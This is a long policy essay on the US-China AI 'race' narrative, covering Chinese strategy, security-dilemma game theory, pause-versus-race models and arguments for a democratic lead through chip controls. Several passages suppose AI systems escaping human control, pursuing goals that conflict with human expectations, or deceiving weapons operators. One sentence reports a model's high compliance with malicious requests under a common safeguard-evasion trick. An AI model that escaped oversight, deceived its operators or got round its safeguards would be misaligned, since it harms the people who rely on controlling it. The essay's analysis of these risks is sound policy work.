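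China's published plans give little support to the claim that it is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of the country's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic decline. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a promise that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. On the eve of Xi's visit to Washington, VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described officials intent on having AI used widely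 at home in ways they could monitor and steer.

Critics of the narrative also cite funding. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than the plans, because it may reflect what Chinese companies can afford rather than what they want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Yi-Ling Liu that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. A country that holds back because it lacks chips might change course if it got them.

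The plans describe the Chinese state, whereas in the United States companies are doing most of the racing. The title of Ó hÉigeartaigh's article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, makes the same uneven comparison. The contrast is less sharp between the two countries' companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Even in 2025, Amadori and colleagues saw signs of growing state interest. They cited a Chinese investment of a trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that Chinese AI leaders had been warned not to travel to the United States, where the authorities might press them for secrets or detain them.

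The news since May 2026 has been less reassuring. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in AI that improves itself. In July, an academic called the contest with America a "knockout game" that China could not afford to lose (Zhou, 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford to lose*). By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger jacquesthibs collected these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) and concluded that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously as a goal, but not yet superintelligence.

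In the same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with what people expect of it and which might endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning weakens the claim that Chinese officials see AI only as a technology like electricity. But the journal treated the explosion as a danger rather than a goal. It also did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers doubt that it was announcing a change of policy.

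China can emphasize adoption and still be competing. Di takes the subtitle of *China's AI Strategy*, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", from Mao's method of winning a civil war. A country can avoid its rival's race because it has found a way to compete that suits it better.

Nothing in the published plans shows the Chinese government racing to build superintelligence, so to that extent Ó hÉigeartaigh's main claim holds. The wider claim, that only Americans are pursuing the technology that might lead to superintelligence, was less convincing by December 2026 than it had been in 2025.

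The writer Dan Wang, like Arbel and Tokson, doubts that any lead in AI would last, and he notes that America could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. His doubt weakens one reason to worry about even a reluctant competitor, which is that coming second could mean subjection. Sam Roggeveen takes up the nuclear example in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. He argues that being first with nuclear weapons mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second or third mattered much in the Cold War. By that reasoning, it makes sense to talk of a race only if both AI turns out to be a more powerful weapon than even the bomb and the two countries are already in a struggle for survival.

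### Whether the words changed policy

Even if the strong form of the race narrative is false, it would do little harm if governments would have adopted the same policies without it. To show that the narrative changed policy, critics need cases in which the language came first, officials acted on it, and the rivalry alone would not have led them to do the same. Quotations from the years in which policy hardened are not enough.

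*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, has the closest evidence on the order of events. Industry witnesses argued that unrestricted development protected American values against China, and several senators then took up the argument. The analysis does not show that any senator voted differently as a result, and many senators had already worried about China for years.

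Officials' own words are better evidence of motive. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior staff came back to China, and that the administration had calculated each move to keep China from beating the United States on AI. These officials evidently acted on the belief that they were in a race, but where they got that belief is less certain. Transformer traces it to a small network of researchers, foundations and technology leaders who thought AGI was near, but officials could also have drawn it from China's own 2017 plan.

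The Biden and Trump administrations both said that America must beat China, yet Biden's officials restricted chip exports while Trump's allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The shared goal of winning therefore cannot have determined both policies. One explanation is that the two administrations defined winning differently. Many of Biden's advisers expected AGI soon and wanted to deny China the means to build it, whereas several of Trump's reject that premise and measure victory by market share. If so, beliefs about the race do shape policy, but the details of those beliefs matter far more than the word "race". The other explanation is that different companies influenced each president, since Anthropic's outlook matched Biden's policy and Nvidia's matches Trump's. An official who changed position on chips after changing their mind about AGI, with no change in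 their ties to industry, would be evidence for the first explanation.

Race talk has also failed more often than its critics suggest. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Yi-Ling Liu it was an "open secret" that you can get anything done in Washington by attaching the word China to it. But OpenAI's pitch to the intelligence officials failed. In 2025 Congress considered but did not enact a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, though its supporters said that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Governor Gavin Newsom did veto SB 1047, as the lobbyists wanted, but in his veto message he objected that the bill singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

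The most serious causal claim is that American talk of a race could drive China to start one. This is the central warning of a collection of Cambridge essays that the Bennett School (2026) published in June. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the contributors think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. Sacks saw a small example in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this sentence made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes how American rhetoric could push China toward a race, by weakening the people there who argue for caution.

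Such cases are hard to isolate, because Chinese officials have had to respond to chip controls as well as speeches. If China does begin to race, critics will also call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, while their opponents will take it as proof that they were right all along. The timing could help show which explanation is correct. If Chinese planners adopted superintelligence as a goal soon after American declarations, and cited them, the critics would have a strong case. What happened in 2026 looks different. Chow reported on Chinese companies' interest in self-improving AI alongside Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was moving closer to it, which suggests that the companies were watching a competitor's progress at least as closely as a politician's speeches.

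On the evidence so far, talk of an AI race has helped companies argue for policies they already wanted and given officials a respectable reason to put safety second. It is much less certain that the United States and China would have reached an agreement without such talk.

### The critics' own interests

Critics judge the race narrative partly by who benefits from it, so it is fair to ask whether they benefit from rejecting it. Many of them want stricter AI regulation, and the race with China is the most common argument against it. Amadori and colleagues end their study by calling for urgent international coordination. The think tank CEPA, which considers the arms-race metaphor lazy, notes that people who declare an arms race often want more spending, but some want measures to reduce the danger. Safety campaigners can also use talk of a race as a warning.

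Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both sides of this debate. Yi-Ling Liu discloses that it is the main funder of Transformer, which her co-author Hashim edits, and that it supports the centre where she is a resident journalist. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and funded two of the research organisations that she credits with shaping the Biden administration's fear of losing a race to AGI. Its grants are therefore a poor guide to which side a recipient will take. Anyone can check factual claims, such as whether the AI+ Initiative mentions superintelligence, regardless of the motives or funding of the person making them.

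Beijing also has an interest in this view, because Americans would have one less reason to restrict chip sales if they stopped thinking of AI as a race. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run magazine Beijing Review, raises the question of whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without letting rivalry turn into domination. American lobbyists have made use of this overlap with Beijing's interests. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, accused lawmakers like him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

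The criticism isn't wrong just because it suits the Chinese government, but Chinese state media apply it unevenly. The experts Qi quoted in the Global Times blamed Americans for zero-sum thinking, yet in the same article they interpreted both the call to slow AI down and the refusal to do so as plans to contain China.

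## The view that the rivalry is real and the language only reflects it

Realists in international relations argue that the United States and China would have reason to fear each other's AI even if every politician stopped calling its development a race. They start from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect them from attack, a condition they call anarchy. Under anarchy, a government has to consider what a rival could do with a powerful technology, whatever the rival has promised. On this view, leaders talk about winning because losing could be dangerous.

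Good intentions do not remove the danger, because leaders cannot bind their successors. Jervis (1978) made this point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on why peaceful states arm against each other. American chip policy changed direction when Trump followed Biden, so Chinese planners cannot assume that the next American president will keep the current one's promises. American planners face the same uncertainty about Xi's successor.

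### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own protection often frightens its neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that it could help the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany meant to use its fleet against them, but that they overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

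The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. If attacking is easier, even peaceful states are tempted to strike first and must react quickly to every increase in a rival's arms. If defending is easier, each side can offset the other's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the competition subsides.

It also matters whether states can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. A country that builds only fortresses makes itself safer without threatening anyone, but its neighbours are warned if it starts buying siege guns. Jervis thought that an advantage for defenders only eases the dilemma, while a clear distinction between defensive and offensive preparations nearly abolishes it. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell what a rival's weapons are for.

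Fear of being cheated is greatest when a state could not survive a mistake. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters predicted that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage reason as the supporters did, and consider even a small chance of being cheated too great.

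### Whether AI makes the dilemma severe

Rendall and colleagues collect several reasons to think that AI could favour attackers. It might help states or small groups invent biological weapons. It might also find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence, either of which would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist whom they cite, is less worried because he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can settle this yet, but even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. If self-improving AI would let a small lead grow, moving first might be an advantage even if no particular weapon favours attack.

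It is much clearer that states will struggle to tell defensive AI from offensive AI. Diplomats struggled to make this distinction even for ordinary weapons at the disarmament conferences between the world wars, where the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Most countries did at least agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack. AI has no such clear cases, since a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them. From the outside, a data centre looks the same whether its owner is designing medicines or planning cyberattacks. Governments also cannot count AI as they count planes and missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues worry that two states could study the same evidence and each conclude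 that it would win a war.

Export controls raise the same difficulty. They keep chips from Chinese carmakers and hospitals as well as weapons makers, so Beijing cannot easily tell whether American officials intend them to be defensive.

Safety research is a partial exception. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly want governments to share solutions to the alignment problem, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is also a better weapon.

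It is uncertain whether AI favours attack, but its civilian, defensive and offensive uses are already hard to separate. That difficulty would be enough to produce serious mistrust between two great powers even if neither had any nationalists.

### A game with two states

A simple game shows how two governments that both want to slow down could end up racing. Each chooses to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The scores are invented, but they are ranked as in the stag hunt, which Jervis also used. The table gives one government's scores, and the same scores apply to the other with the roles reversed.

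| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual slowing best. But a state that expects its rival to race should race too, since it then scores 2 instead of 0. The decision depends on p, the chance that the rival will slow:

- Slowing is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p on average.
- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average.

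Slowing is better when 4p > 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3. If each government is 70 per cent sure that the other will slow, slowing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both slow. If each is 60 per cent sure, slowing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 4. Neither government in the example is nationalist, aggressive or mistaken about its interests.

Nationalism could make matters worse in three ways.

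**It could lower trust.** Suppose a year of hostile speeches reduces each government's confidence in the other from 70 to 60 per cent. Both switch from slowing to racing, although nothing else has changed. Jervis described how such distrust reinforces itself. When a hunter voices doubts about his companions, they fear that he will desert and become more likely to desert first.

**It could punish leaders who slow down.** Suppose a leader who slows loses c points at home, whatever the rival does, because voters or party colleagues see slowing as surrender. Slowing is then worth 4p − c, and it is better than racing only when p exceeds (2 + c)/3. A penalty of half a point raises the required confidence that the rival will slow from 67 to 83 per cent. At c = 1 the threshold is 100 per cent, and the leader does no better by slowing than by racing even if the rival is certain to slow. Political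 scientists have run experiments on whether voters impose such penalties, but the size of c here is an assumption.

**It could make a rival's loss attractive in itself.** If each state subtracts k times its rival's score from its own, mutual slowing is worth 4 − 4k, while racing alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets nothing. If the rival slows, racing is better once k exceeds 1/4. If the rival races, racing is better for any positive k, since 2 − 2k is always more than −3k. So when k is above 1/4, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

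This last change is the most damaging, because it turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. At k = 1/2, racing alone is worth 3, mutual slowing 2, mutual racing 1 and slowing alone −1.5. Both states would still prefer mutual slowing to mutual racing, but trust no longer helps, because a state that is sure its rival will slow down will race. Inspections could increase trust but could not remove a state's wish to see the other side lose, although an agreement with heavy enough penalties for racing might still hold.

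A realist would add that a government may worry about its rival's gains without being nationalist. Wealth and technology can become military power, so a rival's success today may become a threat in ten years. Washington's concern about its relative position is therefore not enough to establish how much of that concern comes from national pride and how much from prudence.

### Whether racing serves a state's own interests

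The game's conclusions depend on its scores, and three papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that racing is worth less than its supporters think. The philosopher Leonard Dung co-wrote all three, so they are not fully independent.

In the earliest, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing or probably will. They accept all four at first, and later question the decisive advantage and the rival's intentions. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and change its scores in three steps:

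| | Both slow | Race alone | Both race | Slow alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The payoff for mutual racing falls because racing raises several separate risks, including misuse of AI, nuclear instability and loss of control. It also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Racing alone loses a point because the side behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive. Mutual slowing gains two points because cooperation would reduce all these dangers and might make war less likely, and the revised payoffs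 make the game a stag hunt.

The case for slowing depends mostly on the increase from 3 to 5. Without it, a state that has any doubt about its rival still does better by racing. With it, slowing is the better choice once the chance that the rival slows exceeds one third. The numbers show only an order of preference, so one third is not an estimate of anything. But a realist can fairly object that the extra points depend on successful cooperation, and the dispute is about whether rivals can achieve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also do not say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state's own choice affects what its rival does.

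Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also examine an alternative that requires no goodwill. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about this. It might gain time, but a government that wrongly suspected a hidden project could start a nuclear crisis, and better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without large, vulnerable data centres.

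Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence. Their model has two states that each choose once, to pause or to race. If a state that paused wins, its AI is safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states C. Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let B be 0.15 divided by σ, a measure of uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

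C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1.

A state whose rival races should still pause if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, with σ at 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, which is a strong temptation. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. Between these values they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it trusts the other to do so.

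If the rivals are unequal and the leader would win nine times out of ten, the leader pauses once C passes about 1, even if it must do so alone, but the laggard does not join until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader slows and the laggard races to overtake it. A large lead can make a joint pause harder to reach, because the state that is behind must fear catastrophe more before it will give up its chance of winning.

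Roussel and colleagues count hostility between the states as part of W, so W is one way nationalism can affect the model's results. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 cuts the lower threshold for evenly matched states from 1.6 to 0.8. However, the model leaves out domestic politics, and in it both states know C, whereas real governments act on what they believe about it. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is rising, citing the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, opinion polls, the declaration signed by 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit, and the new government institutes for AI safety. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. By September 2026 many company leaders were more frightened, but the American president was dismissing the danger of extinction. In the model, a leader who puts C near zero should race against an equal. Two members of the team also work for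 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The third paper, by Rendall and colleagues, uses argument instead of a formal model. They assume that AGI could arrive within decades or sooner, that superintelligence might soon follow, and that governments may believe the first to build it could dominate the world. They conclude that in a race, each country risks its rival winning, the competition causing a war, and humans losing control of AI altogether. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless, but think clear signs of an intelligence explosion might change that. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

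Loss of control over AI would hurt both rivals, whichever of them caused it, so they have a common interest that an ordinary arms race lacks. Rendall and colleagues therefore advise Washington to work on safety and avoid provoking a China that does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Their argument is a good reason to rank mutual slowing first, but it does not explain how either government could become confident enough in the other to choose it. They also suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but would weaken the fear that is supposed to unite the two sides.

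### Waiting for a crisis

A disaster might create that confidence if argument and goodwill cannot. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, argues that durable international rules may come only after a crisis. According to the paper, the obstacles lie in the main players' interests, so better summits and clearer principles will not remove them. The United States has most of the leading companies and no incentive to bind them by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would reveal confidential details of its models to outsiders. Other countries want access to the technology too much to insist on strict rules.

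A crisis could change these calculations by making inaction worse than agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety norms, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which produced the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. Experts had understood both kinds of risk beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that past crises have not reliably produced good rules. The response to COVID-19, for example, was disjointed. Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments do best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring, and therefore recommend drafting treaties and setting up emergency channels in advance.

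These precedents show that a crisis can help, but disasters that led to treaties are easier to remember than those that did not. An AI crisis could also divide rivals, because a government might mistake a runaway AI agent for a foreign cyberattack. The radiation from Chernobyl, by contrast, plainly came from a Soviet reactor.

Events since March 2026 only partly fit the argument. OpenAI's accident in July helped persuade Altman and Amodei that development should slow, but it did not lead the American and Chinese governments to agree on binding limits. Yet the two countries had begun talks, without a catastrophe, six months after Wilkinson and colleagues said discussions on global AI governance were at a standstill.

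### How language enters the structure

The realist case treats fear as a response to facts, but governments respond to facts as they understand them. Jervis himself devoted much of his article to beliefs. In 1914 European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, so they hurried to strike first. The war showed that trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. The incentive to strike first had come from a mistaken belief about weapons the armies already had. After the war Britain and France faced the same Germany, yet the French saw a much greater threat.

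Language helps form such beliefs, partly by determining which options officials consider. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. An official who thinks of AI only as a race can likewise fail to consider the value of both sides slowing down.

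Language also affects how officials interpret complaints. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors. A country that felt threatened, he said, should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Someone who reasons like this will treat a rival's fear as evidence of bad intentions. If American officials regard export controls as obviously defensive, China's objections will make them more suspicious.

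Realists can point to a strong example from the 1930s. The British had learned to worry about provoking insecure neighbours, and they treated Hitler's Germany as one. Their restraint did not make Hitler peaceful, and Jervis writes that it helped destroy Europe. Describing a rival in charitable language can mislead a government as badly as describing it in hostile language, and neither changes how many chips the rival has.

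In the game, therefore, the structure determines how much confidence a state needs, and language influences how much it has. But the structure is not fully separate from language, because the scores depend on beliefs about what a winner would gain and how bad a catastrophe would be. AI makes such beliefs unusually easy to sway. A government that could count its rival's AI systems and see what they were for would have less reason to judge the rival by its speeches.

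## The view that democracies should secure a lead before they negotiate

Realists expect a strong rival to be dangerous however it governs itself, but several prominent people in American AI think its form of government matters most. They think powerful AI could make a dictatorship permanent and let it dominate other countries, so they see who builds it first as a moral question as well as a strategic one. They are willing to talk to China about safety, but they want democracies to be far ahead when serious bargaining begins.

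### From Aschenbrenner to Anthropic

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as American technology was in the Gulf War, when a coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. He wants democracies to have a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years, and he calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks the United States should wait until it is clearly going to win before offering China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return it would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

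Amodei proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer a share in the benefits of AI to any that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme had offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War.

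Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad. Anthropic sometimes calls this a race, but it warns that the word wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Aschenbrenner does believe in such a finish line, since he expects a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence to mean complete dominance.

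Their shared argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will confer great military and political power.
2. An authoritarian lead would be much worse than a democratic one.
3. Democracies can keep a lead by controlling exports of chips.
4. A large lead makes a later agreement easier.

### How much power AI would confer

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks such comparisons skip most of the steps between a better model and a military victory. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would lead in, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories,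 cars and hospitals. Military drones require minerals, energy, factories and trained units as well as AI. In his view, a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence would lead to the factories. He expects it to solve robotics, and robots to build more factories, until the leading side has far more weapons as well as better ones.

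Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that no amount of AI would make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed equal. The attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from networks. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, a lead is worth less than Aschenbrenner supposes, and Washington and Beijing share the worst danger.

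Amodei replied to this kind of objection in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or deceive the people who operate the weapons, and that a country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that perhaps none of this is feasible but considers the stakes too high to rely on deterrence. He thinks other defences would work only for a country with comparable AI. This is a reason for democracies to avoid falling far behind, but it does not show that they need a large lead.

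Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but, in the passages on China, treats it as a tool that states control. The two fears are compatible, because nobody knows which danger will materialise, but they support different policies. The more likely developers are to lose control of their systems, the less a lead is worth and the more it matters how fast they built those systems to gain it.

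### Whether an authoritarian lead would be worse

Anthropic's main moral argument is that AI could automate repression, so dictators would no longer depend on people who sometimes refuse orders. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police that never mutiny and AI systems that examine every citizen for dissent, so a ruler would not have to fear a coup or an uprising. He favours democracy, he writes, "because I don't know what the right values are" and because free societies can discover and correct their mistakes. His argument therefore does not depend on Western values being superior.

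Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take less care. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

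*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that other countries should worry about whether a government is aggressive rather than whether it is authoritarian, since "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people. By that standard, the essay says, Amodei is helping to arm the wrong country, because the American government had just invaded one sovereign state and was trying to starve another.

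Amodei replies that China already exports surveillance technology to other autocracies, and that a world of evenly matched powers could still end up like *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each autocracy repressing its own people and nobody able to overthrow it. The second point is a good reason to fear a dictatorship's use of AI, but a weaker reason to seek a lead. A government does not need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages. If China can build adequate AI of its own, an American lead of 12 to 24 months would not end the repression there.

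He also accepts much of the criticism of democracies. He ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, and ranks AI companies such as his own fourth. He would therefore let democracies use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and would rule out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Whether a democracy obeys such a rule depends on its courts and legislature.

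Democracies' record on safety is mixed too. In 2023 and 2024 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, acknowledged the risks of AI, but Lawfare observed that their 2025 statement was almost entirely about its benefits. The claim that AI could make a dictatorship unusually hard to remove is well founded, but recent American policy gives limited support to the forecast that democracies will set safer rules.

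### Whether chip controls can keep the lead

Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025).

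These figures raise an obvious difficulty. If Chinese developers have so few chips, why were they only months behind after more than three years of controls? Anthropic blames evasion:

- **Smuggling.** American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Foreign data centres.** Chinese companies use American chips in Southeast Asia over the internet, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them.
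- **Distillation.** Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI services and train their own models on the answers.

The other possible explanation is that chips matter less than Anthropic thinks. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points to DeepSeek, which outperformed several leading American models with a fraction of the computing power, and concludes that the controls slow China down while "only postponing the inevitable". In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra answers by asking where China would be if it had chips as well as talent and energy. Anthropic adds that researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms, so a shortage of chips slows that work too.

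Both sides therefore accept that the controls delay China. Amodei thinks delay is enough, because he expects the critical period for powerful AI to fall within the next several years. Closing the gaps in the controls would test Anthropic's account. If Chinese models still stayed within a few months of American ones, evasion could no longer explain their progress.

Aschenbrenner had less faith in chips. He thought China could make good enough ones itself and build power stations much faster than the United States. In a decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has. He feared theft most. A spy who copied a finished model could wipe out a two-year lead at once, so he wanted American laboratories to improve their security before anything else.

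The controls also need political support, which has been unreliable. When the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, Amodei called it "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay restricted but saw an opportunity in getting the rest of the world to use American technology. Amodei rejects that argument, comparing it to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

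### Whether a lead brings rivals to the table

A lead gives democracies time to work on safety. Amodei argued in his September essay that they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay to make superintelligence safer. That delay would use a quarter of a two-year lead, but a country only two months ahead would end up four months behind. Anthropic expects a close contest to make companies skip safety tests and make governments hesitate to regulate.

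Aschenbrenner argues against an early treaty because the temptation to cheat would be too strong. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. With AI, he thinks, a few months of secret work could bring complete dominance, and no treaty could hold when cheating offered so much. This is a serious objection to an agreement that neither side can verify. But in his Cold War example the two powers were roughly equal, and the cuts were stable because neither was about to win.

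The timing of Aschenbrenner's own plan is a problem, because China would have to do nothing while the American lead grew and then trust a promise of non-interference from a country it could no longer resist. Bauschard thinks Beijing might instead see a "closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects themselves. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that the belief alone could provoke an attack. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives to strike first will initially be "tremendous". He hopes that a generous offer will make China prefer negotiation to sabotage, but he would not make the offer until the most dangerous period had begun.

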